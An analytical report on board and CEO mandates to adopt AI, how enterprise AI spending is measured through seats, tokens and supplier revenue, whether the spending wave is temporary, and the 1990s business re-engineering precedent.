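# Board mandates to adopt AI: whether they are temporary, and what happens to business spending after them

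## What a board mandate is and how AI spending is counted

A board mandate to adopt AI is an instruction from a company's board of directors or chief executive to adopt artificial intelligence, often with targets, deadlines or reviews. Many companies have issued one since 2023, frequently before anyone had measured a return. The pressure to adopt AI continues. *CEOs want to ramp up their AI spending as FOMO kicks on* (Davison, 2026) reports that 67% of chief executives in a survey by Cisco, which sells AI equipment, worried that they were investing too little.

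Companies have been through such drives before, with business re-engineering, the Year 2000 deadline, cloud computing and blockchain. Business scholars use the term "management fashion" for a technique that spreads because managers believe good managers use it, and fades when that belief passes. Anyone estimating future demand for AI needs to know whether AI mandates are a management fashion, and how much businesses will keep spending once the urgency has gone. Current spending includes both purchases that firms would make anyway and purchases they make because of pressure from the board, so extrapolating from the total treats both as permanent.

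Suppliers have already committed money based on such forecasts. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has signed purchase commitments and leases worth about $895 billion, according to *Anthropic*, a company profile by the research firm Sacra. Of that, $69.8 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Its customers had contracted for $13.8 billion of future revenue, less than the company's third-quarter sales. The rest of its future revenue depends on customers choosing to keep buying. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Rolfes writes that to buy the shares, investors must believe the company can turn surging consumption into durable revenue.

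### From the boardroom to the staff review

Investors can question a chief executive on an earnings call, vote against directors or sell their shares, but they cannot order a purchase. The board has more power because it approves large budgets and can dismiss the chief executive, but it does not run the company. PwC's *Board oversight of AI transformation* describes the board's job as overseeing management's decisions and holding management accountable for results. BCG's *Targets over Tools* goes further by recommending quarterly milestones and a dashboard that makes progress with AI as visible as cost or risk. Both consultancies sell AI services. A board that follows this advice can make the chief executive show evidence of progress every quarter. BCG wants this evidence to be productivity gains and shorter cycle times, but counts of licences and active users are much easier to collect.

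Below the board, authority over AI and control of the money for it often belong to different people. Verdantix's *Too Many Stakeholders Are Spoiling The AI Broth* (2026) draws on interviews with 306 senior leaders responsible for AI strategy. The chief executive had the final say on major AI investments at 40% of organisations, and the chief information officer or head of IT at 23%. About 48% of respondents had a chief AI officer, but only 4% named that person as the final decision-maker. Mortgage Professional's *Chief AI officers lack control over AI spending* (2026) reports a similar finding from an IBM study. Meanwhile, funding has been moving into central technology departments. AI spending can therefore continue in the IT budget after the chief executive loses interest, or the chief information officer can cut it while the chief executive is still calling for urgency. The second case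 seems plausible because Verdantix found chief information officers more worried than other respondents about unclear returns.

A budget for AI licences does not ensure that employees use them. Some mandates come without a budget, so they add urgency but no spending. *Managing the AI mandate upward* (Indig and Johnson, 2026) describes instructions to marketing teams that come "with no definition of done and no real resourcing attached."

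Some employers set targets to get staff to use the AI they have bought. Slashdot's *Is Mandating AI Use in the Workplace Backfiring?* (2026) relays a Washington Post report of workplaces that require staff to consume a specific amount of AI output or log a set amount of time on AI platforms. The best evidence on the effect of such targets comes from *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026), which studied a large medical-device company that told roughly 5,000 employees to submit at least 200 queries a month to an internal AI assistant. First-time use rose significantly, but query counts clustered at the 200-query minimum, and 31% of queries were repeats or unrelated to the job.

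The company then revised its incentives and cut the target to 100. Because branches made the change at different times, the researchers could estimate its effect. Query volume fell by 30%, and repeated or off-task queries accounted for about nine-tenths of the fall. The change in useful queries was too small to distinguish from zero, while monthly sales among sales employees rose by 7%. A target can evidently make employees try a tool and raise the number of queries. But this is evidence from one company, and because it kept a target, we can't tell how much use would continue without one.

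Performance reviews are the last link between a board's mandate and its staff. Mimecast, a cybersecurity company, grades employees on AI but gives no credit for saving time, according to *Why one company won't reward workers for the time AI saves them* (Stoller, 2026). Grades can make employees show that they have done something with AI, but they can't ensure that the results justify the cost. Employers can also change the review criteria at any time. *Companies rethinking approach of pushing staff to just use AI more* (The Irish Times, 2026) reports that some were already changing their incentives by July 2026 as costs became a problem. Pressure on staff can therefore ease even when the board is as keen on AI as before.

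### Seats, tokens and pilots

Enterprise AI spending is what organisations pay to use AI through subscriptions, metered use of models, and applications built on models. How closely this spending follows the mandate depends a good deal on the type of contract.

A seat licence is a fixed monthly fee for each named user, which the firm owes whether or not that person uses the product. At $20 a month, the price Sacra gives for a standard Claude team seat on annual billing, 500 seats cost $120,000 a year. Buying seats makes it easy for a firm to comply with a mandate on paper. It also creates what researchers call an assimilation gap, the difference between how many firms have bought a technology and how many use it regularly. If 80 firms in 100 have bought it and 30 use it regularly, the gap is 50 percentage points.

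Under usage-based pricing, the charge rises with the amount used. AI use is usually measured in tokens, units of text that are each roughly a short word or part of one; a 1,000-token passage is a page or two. Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 model at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A job that reads 100,000 tokens and writes 10,000 therefore costs 30 cents, and 10,000 such jobs cost $3,000. AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps, call the model repeatedly, so a company's bill can multiply even if no more employees use AI. Many contracts combine a seat fee for access with usage-based charges.

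The distinction affects how quickly spending can fall after a mandate. A firm that pays by usage can cut its spending immediately, while a firm with annual seats has to wait until renewal, so its spending can continue for some months after its enthusiasm fades. Usage-based charges made up 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions made up 21%. Price changes can also raise or lower a firm's bill when its use of AI stays the same. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Proposed IPO Will Change The Economics Of Enterprise AI* argues that suppliers still partly subsidise AI use and that scrutiny from public shareholders will end this.

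Companies usually run a pilot, a limited trial, before deciding whether to expand either kind of contract to full size. A three-month pilot for 50 people on $20-a-month seats costs $3,000, while a year of the same seats for 5,000 people costs $1.2 million. The number of pilots is therefore a poor guide to spending. A company could abandon ten pilots with little effect on its bill, or satisfy its board by launching ten at very little cost. *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully* (Gross, 2026) cites Gartner data suggesting that most companies have not yet succeeded in deploying AI widely.

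### Urgency, use and spending

After a mandate, urgency, use and spending can fade separately. Urgency is the pressure from leadership, visible in board agendas, targets and reviews. Use is the work that people and programs do with AI. Spending is what the business is billed for AI.

Measures of AI adoption would differ even if adoption did not change over time. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares three of them. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one part of their organisation. Among American businesses in transaction data from Ramp, a spending platform, 55.9% paid for an AI product in September 2026. A representative US Census Bureau survey, which asked about the previous two weeks, found that 19.8% of businesses were using AI in the period to early May. All three figures could be right, because a company can use a free tool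 without making a payment, or pay for subscriptions that its staff don't use.

A hypothetical insurer with 1,000 employees shows how the three can diverge over time. In the first year, its board discusses AI at every meeting, and the chief executive buys everyone a $20 seat. About 300 people use it in a normal week. In the second year, the board is busy with a merger, and nobody mentions AI targets again. The finance department cuts the seats to 400. By then, the claims department has built an agent that reads 40,000 claim files a month for $1 each. In the third year, the department switches to a model at half the price and sends it 50,000 files a month.

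| Year | Pressure from the board | Seats | Claims read per month | Cost per claim | AI bill for the year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Strong | 1,000 | 0 | – | $240,000 |
| 2 | None | 400 | 40,000 | $1.00 | $576,000 |
| 3 | None | 400 | 50,000 | $0.50 | $396,000 |

In the second year, spending more than doubles even though urgency disappears from the board minutes. The bill then falls by 31% in the third year, while the agent reads 25% more claims. Someone who looked only at the board minutes, or only at the third-year invoice, would have wrongly concluded that the company was giving up on AI.

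Price cuts have so far had a modest effect on AI spending. According to Sacra, Anthropic estimated that they reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. Its revenue still grew by 47% because use grew faster than prices fell.

### Reading demand from suppliers' accounts

Few companies publish what they spend on AI, so forecasters mostly infer it from the revenue of the firms that sell it. The most quoted figure is annualised revenue, or run rate, which scales revenue from a recent month or quarter up to a year, so $1 billion in a month becomes $12 billion. This method can mislead because it treats one-off spending as if it recurred. Willison (2026), a software developer who tracked Anthropic's announcements, cited an AI consultant who told the news site Axios that one client spent half a billion dollars in a single month after failing to limit its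 employees' use of Claude. Annualising that month's revenue would count the client's spending as $6 billion a year.

Growth also distorts annualised revenue. Sacra estimates Anthropic's at $80 billion at the end of October 2026, whereas four times its third-quarter revenue is about $68 billion. The figure also depends on what a company counts as its own sales. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put OpenAI's at $50 billion; the earlier, higher figure had included sales through partners in full.

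None of these totals can separate increased spending by existing customers from spending by new ones. A forecaster needs to track the spending of cohorts, which are groups of customers who started in the same period. Suppose that customers who started in 2024 spent $10 million that year and $8 million in 2025, while customers who started in 2025 spent $6 million that year. The supplier's revenue has risen from $10 million to $14 million even though its original customers are leaving or cutting back.

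Net revenue retention is this year's revenue from last year's customers divided by what they paid last year, counting cancellations, cuts and increases. For the cohort in the example, it is 80%. In June 2026 PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026) estimated Anthropic's net revenue retention at 140%, with an upper bound of 170%. The company's own filing reported about 900%, which means existing customers were paying, on average, about nine times as much as a year earlier.

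That is strong evidence against the idea that firms bought AI for show and then forgot about it, but it is a limited guide to future spending. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, so a few very large accounts may heavily affect the average. The figure also covers a period when boards were still pressing hard, so it doesn't show what the same customers would have spent without that pressure. Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* lists what else investors would want to know: how many customers pay, how much of their usage they have committed to by contract, and whether they consistently expand.

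Data-centre investment is different from what customers spend on AI, though news reports often call it "AI spending". It is what technology companies spend on buildings, chips and power, ahead of the demand these will serve. The two amounts can differ by more than a factor of ten at a single company. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (Rijo, 2026) compares that half-year revenue with at least $269 billion of computing that Anthropic had agreed to buy from Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Customers had already paid the $16.3 billion, whereas the $269 billion is a commitment spread over years, and Anthropic will owe much of it whether or not customers keep buying. Adding the two would also count some money twice, since part of what a customer pays for Claude goes to the owner of the data centre.

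Supplier revenue has a similar but smaller flaw, because it includes payments from individuals for personal plans and from software firms that buy tokens to resell inside their own products.

### What would count as a temporary wave

The wave of AI spending is temporary if firms that bought under a mandate spend less after the pressure ends than they did under the mandate, and keep spending less. A firm that spent $1 million in its last year of pressure, then $600,000, then $500,000, meets this definition. A firm that went from $1 million to $900,000 and then to $1.3 million only paused. A firm whose spending growth slowed from 50% a year to 10% is still spending more than before. By this standard, Anthropic's slowdown from growth of about 144% in the second quarter of 2026 to 47% in the third is not a sign that the wave is temporary. The invented insurer's spending doesn't count as temporary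 either, since its third-year bill is well above what it paid under the mandate.

The second year of low spending matters because the first is hard to interpret. Annual seat licenses delay some cuts until renewal. Dropping a usage target may also cause a sudden fall in spending, mostly because padded usage stops, as at the medical-device company, and useful work can then grow from the lower base. A recession or a price cut can lower the bill while the mandate is still in force, but such a drop doesn't show what would happen to spending without the mandate.

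Falling token prices make it harder to judge whether demand lasts, even after the board's pressure has ended. If a firm's AI bill falls below its old level while its use keeps rising, someone forecasting suppliers' revenue has to count that as lost demand, but someone forecasting computing capacity does not. The test also has to follow the same firms throughout, because total spending can rise for years while every earlier group of firms cuts back, as long as new companies keep starting under their own mandates.

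## How far pressure from the top drives AI adoption

If companies buy AI mainly because their directors fear falling behind, rather than because they expect it to earn back its cost, spending should drop when the fear passes. Surveys of executives show that this fear is common, particularly in Britain and the United States, but an executive who feels pressure might have bought the same tools without it. Experiments and company records are better for separating the two motives, and they suggest that firms do respond to what their rivals do, but that a company's skills and its employees' own interest also matter a good deal. Very little of this research deals with boards directly.

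### Surveys of chief executives

BCG, a consultancy that sells AI services, surveyed 2,360 executives in 16 markets, including 640 chief executives, for *As AI Investments Surge, CEOs Take the Lead*, published in January 2026. Half of the chief executives agreed that their job stability "depends on getting AI investments and strategy right by 2026". Apotheker, in *CEOs are all in on AI but anxieties remain*, reports that more than half of the other executives in the survey thought the chief executive or the board should resign if a poor AI strategy cost the company market share.

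BCG also asked chief executives to pick the statement that best described how they felt about investing in AI. One statement was about expected benefit and another was about pressure.

| Region | "Confident that AI will pay off" | "Pressured to act or risk falling behind" |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 44% | 26% |
| United States | 52% | 23% |
| France, Germany, Italy and Spain | 61% | 19% |
| Middle East and Africa | 63% | 15% |
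| Japan | 70% | 20% |
| Greater China | 73% | 8% |
| India | 76% | 3% |

Even in Britain, more chief executives chose confidence than pressure. But each could choose only one answer, so someone who felt both counts only as confident, and the right-hand column probably understates pressure. The samples also average only 40 chief executives per market, which is too few to take the difference between Britain and the United States seriously, though the difference between Britain and India is large enough.

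Executives in the BCG survey expected to invest about 1.7% of revenue in AI in 2026, compared with about 0.8% in 2025. BCG's definition of AI investment includes data work, staff training and outside partners, so the figure covers much more than what companies pay to use AI. The 2026 figure is planned spending, and BCG compared it with earlier surveys of different samples.

BCG asked what companies would do if their AI investments didn't produce the desired financial results within 12 months. Only 6% said they would pull back. Another 24% would add resources or hire outside experts, and 70% chose "Stay the course/make strategic changes". BCG concludes that 94% of companies will keep investing, but the 70% could include companies that would cut back, since closing half of a company's AI projects could reasonably be called a strategic change.

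Dataiku's *78% of CEOs Say AI Could Cost Them Their Job* (2026) draws on an online Harris Poll survey, conducted from 2 February to 2 March 2026, of 900 chief executives in eight countries. Their companies all had more than $500 million in annual revenue, or the regional equivalent. Dataiku sells a platform for building and managing AI. 80% of the chief executives said their job would be at risk by the end of the year if AI failed, compared with 50% in BCG's survey. The gap shows how much such figures depend on the question and the sample.

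Among the American chief executives, 72% said their boards were pressing for measurable results from AI, up from 61% a year earlier. Dataiku gives the worldwide figure as 62% in one place and 67% in another. Some of the change from 2025 may come from differences in who answered, because the earlier survey covered only 500 chief executives, according to Muehmel in *The High-Stakes Reality of Leading With AI*.

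Unlike pressure to buy, pressure for measurable results can lead to cuts. In Dataiku's *71% of CIOs Say They Have Until Mid-2026 to Prove AI Value*, chief information officers described a deadline after which they risked losing budget or their jobs. Of the chief executives Dataiku surveyed, 65% worried more about investing too much than too little, while in the Cisco survey 67% worried about investing too little. Both results can hold, because a chief executive could easily fear both falling behind and committing to the wrong supplier. Dataiku tied over-investing to the supplier risk and made chief executives choose between that worry and investing too little.

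Chief executives most directly admitted to buying before the benefits were clear in a survey by IBM (2025), which sells AI software and consulting. IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 2,000 chief executives in 33 countries between February and April 2025, and 64% acknowledged that the risk of falling behind leads them to invest in "some technologies" before they clearly understand the value. That figure is not specific to AI, and a chief executive could agree because of a single purchase. In addition, 65% said their organisation was favouring AI uses based on return on investment, and only 37% thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow".

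BCG, Dataiku and IBM all stand to gain if chief executives believe that their rivals are spending heavily, which may affect the questions these companies ask and the findings they publicise. Their surveys are also biased in the other direction, because few executives like to admit that they spent company money out of fear. Chief executives may exaggerate their own role too. In BCG's survey, 72% called themselves the main decision-maker on AI, whereas Verdantix found that the chief executive had the final say at 40% of organisations.

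### Signs that the fear is wearing off

Rice (2026), in *Analyst Take*, a note published on 31 March by the research firm Gartner, describes "FOMO-fatigue" among chief information officers, who were tired of the fear of missing out as competitors race ahead with AI. According to Rice, Gartner's clients were pausing new AI ideas until their current projects delivered. They still wanted to extend the projects they had, and their most common question was how to expand AI across the organisation. This is one analyst's impression of clients, not a survey.

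A survey by Logicalis, a technology services company, supports the same conclusion. IT Brew's *Executives are increasingly talking up AI productivity on earnings calls* reports that 94% of the chief information officers surveyed saw a greater appetite for AI in their organisation than a year before, but 51% thought the company was introducing it too fast.

Companies have also been creating posts that may outlast the urgency to adopt AI. IBM (2026) reported in May that 76% of the organisations in its latest survey of chief executives had a chief AI officer, up from 26% in 2025. MSCI's *Enhancing AI Governance* analysed 1,120 large and medium-sized listed companies and found that the share of boards with an AI expert rose from 15% at the end of 2021 to 25% in mid-2025. Chief AI officers have a personal reason to defend the AI budget after the board moves on, although few have the final say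 over it.

All these readings date from May 2026 or earlier. They don't capture what boards thought after the summer, once costs had become a problem.

### How firms respond to their rivals

Executives can't reliably say whether their company would have bought AI if competitors hadn't. In *Innovation without Borders?*, Baumann, Cullen and colleagues (2026) used an experiment to test the influence of competitors. In late 2025, they asked 3,300 firms in twelve European Union countries to guess what share of similar firms had invested in AI, once for their own country and once for Germany, France and Italy. Most firms guessed too low. The researchers then showed the true figures to a randomly chosen half of the firms.

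UCLA Anderson Review's *Who Cares When Foreigners Adopt AI?* reports that firms that saw the figures planned to put 10.13% of their investment into AI, compared with 8.33% for the others. The firms shown the figures were chosen at random, so the researchers can attribute the difference to the information. They also estimated that when a firm expected one percentage point more of its domestic peers to invest in AI, its own planned rate of AI investment rose by 0.57 points. Expectations about foreign peers had no statistically significant effect.

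The weaker response to foreign firms' purchases suggests that executives also want to keep up with the companies that investors and customers compare them with. If they saw other firms' purchases only as evidence that AI works, a similar firm abroad should be almost as informative as one at home. This isn't conclusive, because domestic firms share a language and laws, which could make their experience more relevant. The experiment also measured plans, and firms may not have spent the money.

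The same method had a different result in Italy, which is another reason for caution. In *The Innovation Race*, Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025) told a random half of the Italian firms in their study how many competitors had adopted AI and robots. They found that this had no significant effect on plans for AI but increased plans for robots. According to UCLA Anderson Review, 44.3% of the informed firms intended to adopt robots by 2027, compared with 37.6% of the others. Italian industry uses robots heavily and has been slower to take up AI, so firms may have found the news about robots easier to act on.

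People inside companies also copy each other. LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026) describes what happened when Microsoft gave a coding agent to tens of thousands of engineers. Engineers had 216% higher odds of trying the agent if more than a quarter of their "skip-level" peers, the colleagues under the same manager's manager, used it. An engineer with a 20% chance of trying it would then have a chance of about 44%. Continued use depended on whether the agent suited the engineer's work. Some of the apparent copying may occur because engineers under the same senior manager often have similar tasks. Still, the medical-device company showed a similar difference between trying a tool and continuing to use it, since its query target brought in new users but also led people to pad their query counts.

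Studies of business networks find that AI spreads through contact, but they can't show whether firms pick up knowledge or anxiety from each other. Hoffreumon and colleagues (2026), in *From the firm- to the application-level*, summarise a study of more than 1.1 million websites in Germany, Austria and Switzerland from 2019 to 2021, in which AI adoption spread like an epidemic through nearby firms and business ties. *Alumni Networks, Board Characteristics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2026) finds that Chinese listed companies in 2018 were more likely to have adopted AI if their chairpersons had stronger alumni connections. Both sets of data predate ChatGPT and the recent mandates.

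If outside shareholders push companies into AI, those with outside shareholders should adopt it sooner. Ferrando, Lamboglia and colleagues (2026), in *Adopting and investing in AI*, find this pattern in the euro area, where listed and venture-backed firms lead in the early stages of adoption. But privately owned firms dominate at more advanced stages, so investors may be able to make a company start using AI without being able to make it use AI deeply. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports that about 70% of euro area firms in a European Central Bank study used AI to some extent in 2025, while only 7% described their use as significant.

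There is little causal evidence about boards themselves. To measure the effect of a mandate, researchers would need to compare similar companies with and without one, where the reason some had a mandate was unrelated to how useful AI was to them. The European experiments changed what firms knew about their rivals but did not change what their directors demanded.

### Capability and workers' own demand

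Firms also differ in how well they can use AI, which affects adoption even without pressure from above. Schubert (2026), in *Organizational Technology Ladders*, makes the strongest causal case for this, using American job advertisements. During the pandemic, some firms had to offer remote work because competitors for the same staff did. That pressure had little to do with AI, so Schubert could use it to isolate the effect of remote work on later AI adoption. A rise of 10 percentage points in a firm's remote hiring in 2021–2022 increased the share of its advertisements mentioning generative AI in 2023–2024 by 0.4 points. The increase was 0.7 points when comparing occupations within the same firm.

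Schubert's explanation is that remote work led firms to invest in digital systems and hire technical and managerial staff, who then made generative AI easier to introduce. Job advertisements show what skills a firm wants, not how much AI it uses or pays for. Still, the finding makes pressure and capability harder to separate, because competitors pushed these firms into remote work, which left them better equipped for the next technology. A board mandate for AI could have a similar effect, even if the board's reason for it was poor.

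The companies that buy AI tend to be well equipped for it. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by OpenAI employees and paid contractors, studied customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. American public companies that adopted it were larger and more valuable than those that did not, and invested more heavily in research. This doesn't rule out pressure, because large companies can spread the fixed costs of AI over more revenue but also often face more competitive pressure to adopt it (*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, 2026).

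Chatterji and colleagues found that the total text ChatGPT Enterprise produced for customers, measured in tokens, grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. Output for organisations that had adopted it by June 2025 grew about fourfold, accounting for roughly half of the total increase. A company that bought the product only to satisfy its board would have had little reason to increase its use that much, unless it also set usage targets.

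Some of the demand comes from employees. Henseke (2026), in *From Exposure to Adoption*, analysed face-to-face interviews with about 36,600 workers in 35 European countries, most of them conducted in the first half of 2024. About 12% used generative AI in their jobs. Workers were more likely to use it if AI could help with many of their tasks. This link was stronger for graduates, people doing abstract work and employees with a say in workplace decisions, but no stronger in larger workplaces. Henseke concludes that workers' skills and the content of their jobs shape adoption alongside company policy.

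Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, find a much larger role for employers. They surveyed about 3,000 workers in each of seven countries in early 2026 and found that 43% of American workers used AI for their job, compared with 32% of European workers. Among workers whose employers provided neither AI tools nor training, 47% of those encouraged to use AI did so, compared with 10% of those who were not encouraged. Among workers given tools but no encouragement or training, 21% used AI. Differences in encouragement statistically accounted for about 80% of the gap in use between the United States and Europe.

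Bick and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Employers may encourage AI most in the jobs where it is most useful, and workers who already use it may be more likely to notice the encouragement. Encouragement is also milder than a mandate with targets and reviews. The two studies may describe different periods, with workers leading in 2024 and employers playing a bigger part by 2026. If so, much of the use that began with workers should continue after a mandate ends, though the company will still have to decide whether to pay for it.

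### Copying to protect a reputation

Economists have two standard models of why sensible people copy others against their own judgement. David Scharfstein and Jeremy Stein published the first, reputational herding, in *Herd Behavior and Investment* (1990). In their model, only some managers are able, and nobody, including the managers themselves, knows which ones. Able managers tend to reach the same view of an investment because they receive real information about it, while the others receive only noise. Agreement with other managers is therefore a sign of ability.

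Suppose that half of all managers are able, that able managers always receive the same signal, and that the rest receive random ones. An outsider sees two managers make the same decision and assumes that each acted on their own information. The chance that a given one of them is able, as the outsider should judge it, rises from 50% to 60%. If the two had made different decisions, it would have fallen to 33%. A manager who doubts the value of AI but has seen a rival adopt it therefore has a good reason to adopt it too. If AI then disappoints, both managers can blame bad luck because they made the same mistake, whereas a manager who stayed out alone and was wrong would not have that excuse.

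BCG's findings on job security fit this model well. If colleagues think that losing market share through a weak AI strategy is grounds for resignation, buying AI is a way to protect one's job. But it may offer less protection than in the model. In Dataiku's survey, 75% of chief executives expected a fellow chief executive to lose their job over a failed AI strategy or an AI crisis, so adopting AI can evidently put jobs at risk too.

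Reputational herding ends when managers can spend less without looking foolish, for example because several respected companies have cut back. Poor results at a single company may not end it, since some managers had doubts from the start and went along anyway. Once respected companies cut back, others can follow quickly, because managers can now protect their reputations by cutting too.

### Copying because others may know better

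Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch set out the second model in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (1992). In it, nobody cares about reputation, and firms decide in turn whether to adopt a technology. Each has some private evidence, such as the result of a pilot, and can see what earlier firms decided but not the evidence they had. An information cascade begins when the earlier decisions outweigh a firm's own evidence, so that the firm would make the same choice whatever its pilot showed.

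Suppose that AI is equally likely to be worthwhile or not, and that each pilot gives the right answer 70% of the time. A firm whose evidence is evenly balanced tosses a coin. Now suppose that AI is in fact not worthwhile. The first firm has only its own pilot to go on, so there is a 30% chance that it adopts AI by mistake. If it does, the second firm also adopts when its pilot is wrong, and half the time when its pilot is right, because then the evidence is balanced. That makes a 65% chance. The first two firms can leave the third in one of these positions:

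| Decisions of the first two firms | Probability | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Both adopt | 0.30 × 0.65 = 19.5% | Every later firm adopts, wrongly |
| Both decline | 0.70 × 0.85 = 59.5% | Every later firm declines, rightly |
| One adopts, one declines | 21% | The evidence cancels out, and the third firm starts afresh |

If the first two firms both adopt, the third should estimate a 75% chance that AI is worthwhile. A bad result in its own pilot lowers this to 57%, still more than half, so it adopts anyway. Because the third firm would have adopted whatever its pilot showed, the fourth learns nothing from its decision and faces the same choice. If the first two firms disagree, the process repeats with the next pair until two agree. The chance that everyone ends up wrong is 19.5 / (19.5 + 59.5), or about 25%.

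If 101 firms published their pilot results and followed the majority, they would be wrong less than once in 10,000 times. If firms in a cascade settled ties by trusting their own pilot instead of tossing a coin, the chance of a wrong cascade would fall to about 16%.

Cascades are also easy to break, because a thousand adoptions contain no more information than the first two. Suppose an independent public study, also right 70% of the time, finds that AI isn't worthwhile. A firm with a bad pilot now puts the chance that AI is worthwhile at 36% instead of 57%, and declines, while a firm with a good pilot still adopts. Decisions depend on each firm's own pilot again, so later firms can learn from them. Even a study that was right only 57% of the time, and so less reliable than any single pilot, would be enough. If AI is in fact worthwhile, adoption can recover afterwards, because most pilots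 will support it.

### Where boards differ from the cascade model

Firms in the model decide once, but companies using AI decide again at every renewal and can see their own results in between. A firm that ran 11 independent tests, each right 70% of the time, and followed the majority would be wrong about 8% of the time. Repeated decisions should therefore correct many mistakes even without public evidence, if someone measures the results honestly, which padded usage figures make harder.

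In the model, AI is also either worthwhile for every company or for none. Its actual value varies from company to company, and companies seem to take this into account. In BCG's survey, technology companies planned to invest 2.1% of revenue in AI in 2026, while industrial and real estate companies planned to invest 0.8%. This gap is some evidence that boards aren't blindly copying other companies, although they may be copying only those in their own industry.

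Boards often misjudge what other companies are doing. Most firms in the European experiment underestimated how many of their peers had invested in AI. Company disclosures can mislead boards in the opposite direction, leading them to copy investment that may never have happened. *Does technological peer pressure distort the informativeness of corporate AI investment disclosure?* (Ju, 2026) compares how much firms talk about their AI investment with how much they actually invest, and finds that pressure from technologically active peers leads firms to overstate it. Firms that heavily overstated their investment attracted more capital but did not perform better.

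Directors' private evidence may also be worse than the model assumes. Three-quarters of the boards in MSCI's study had no AI expert in mid-2025, and directors who read the same consultants' reports don't have independent evidence. When two boards that relied on the same reports agree, later boards learn less from their agreement than they think, and the risk of a mistaken wave is higher than one in four.

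In an information cascade, other firms' decisions matter only as evidence of whether AI is worth buying, but in business they can also change how much a company gains from buying it. If a competitor uses AI to cut its prices, a company may need AI to keep its customers, even if it would have been better off had neither bought it. Studies showing poor average returns won't remove that pressure while the competitor's prices stay low.

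Only 6% of companies in BCG's survey planned to pull back after a disappointing year. A pure information cascade is hard to reconcile with so low a figure. Companies that adopted AI only because others seemed to know better should change their minds quickly when their own results are poor. Fear for reputation and competition with rivals both fit the figure better, as does the simpler explanation that many executives expect AI to take longer than a year to pay off.

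## Re-engineering in the 1990s and the software it left behind

Business process re-engineering meant redesigning a company's work from scratch, usually on orders from the top and with new computer systems. It spread quickly in the early 1990s but had lost much of its reputation by 1996. It is a useful precedent for AI mandates because large companies kept buying enterprise resource planning (ERP) software even as re-engineering fell out of favour. ERP software runs a firm's orders, stock, accounts and payroll from one shared system.

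### What Hammer told companies to do

*Reengineering Work* (Hammer, 1990) argued that companies had earned little from computers because they used them to speed up old procedures. Michael Hammer, a former computer science professor who ran a consulting firm, advised managers to discard those procedures and design new ones. One of his two main examples was Ford, whose North American accounts payable department employed more than 500 people. Its clerks matched each supplier's invoice against the purchase order and the delivery record, and spent most of their time on cases where these disagreed.

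Ford's managers expected better computer systems to cut the department by about 20%. Then they learned that Mazda did the same work with five people. Even allowing for Mazda's smaller size, Ford's department was about five times as big as it should have been. Ford therefore stopped using invoices. A clerk at the loading dock checked each delivery against a database of orders, and the computer prepared the payment. Where Ford introduced this process, staff fell by 75%.

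The second example began with something close to a mandate. The president of Mutual Benefit Life, an insurer, demanded a 60% improvement in productivity before anyone knew how to achieve it. An insurance application could pass through 30 steps and 19 people, and typically took between 5 and 25 days. The insurer gave each application to a single "case manager" supported by software, and the average time fell to between two and five days. The president set a target for the result and left the choice of technology to the team. A target of 200 AI queries a month, like the one at the medical-device company, specifies the technology instead of the result.

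Hammer called re-engineering "an all-or-nothing proposition with an uncertain result" and warned against small, cautious steps. He thought employees would take it seriously only if top managers backed it and outlasted the cynics. He quoted one cynic at an electronics manufacturer, who said that senior managers found "a new religion" every few months and that staff held their breath until it passed.

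### How re-engineering spread and lost its standing

Davenport and Short also wrote about redesigning business processes with information technology that summer, in *The New Industrial Engineering* (1990). In 1993 Hammer and James Champy, president of the consulting firm CSC Index, published *Reengineering the Corporation*, in which they called for "fundamental rethinking and radical redesign of business processes". The book sold more than two million copies, according to Champy and Weger's *Reengineering*.

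*Revisiting Reengineering*, in strategy+business, reports that information technology departments were early supporters of re-engineering because their large computer investments had not paid off as they expected. The idea appealed most to senior executives, who could change the whole company without giving up authority over it. Many of them wanted quick results, and job cuts were the easiest result to measure. Thomas Davenport recalled that Pacific Bell announced it would cut 10,000 jobs through re-engineering when it was nowhere near knowing how many people its new processes would need.

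Surveys suggest that most large American companies took part in re-engineering. *Business Process Reengineering* (Balachandran, 1999) cites a 1994 survey in which 69% of American companies had some re-engineering initiative. In a 1996 survey by Louis Harris & Associates, 60% had undertaken a formal project in the previous two years, mainly to cut costs. CSC Index, which sold re-engineering, ran the 1994 survey, and "some initiative" could mean a single small project. It is also unclear which companies the 69% covers, since Lean Enterprise Institute's *The Reengineering Is Coming* applies the same figure to the Fortune 500.

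strategy+business put the re-engineering consulting business at $50 billion by 1994, and the Lean Enterprise Institute put it at $51 billion by 1995. The institute also reports that large American firms announced about 600,000 layoffs in 1993, and that 18 of the 25 biggest rounds of cuts were at companies that were re-engineering. So many companies were re-engineering that much of this overlap could be coincidence, but it was enough to make re-engineering synonymous with job losses.

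Criticism came from inside the movement. Davenport and Stoddard (1994), in *Reengineering*, still considered re-engineering a powerful approach but complained that the popular literature relied more on hype than on research. From 1995 Hammer, Champy and Davenport each apologised in public, Davenport in the first issue of *Fast Company*. According to strategy+business, all three said they had forgotten about people. That criticism concerns how companies treated their staff and leaves open whether the redesigned processes worked.

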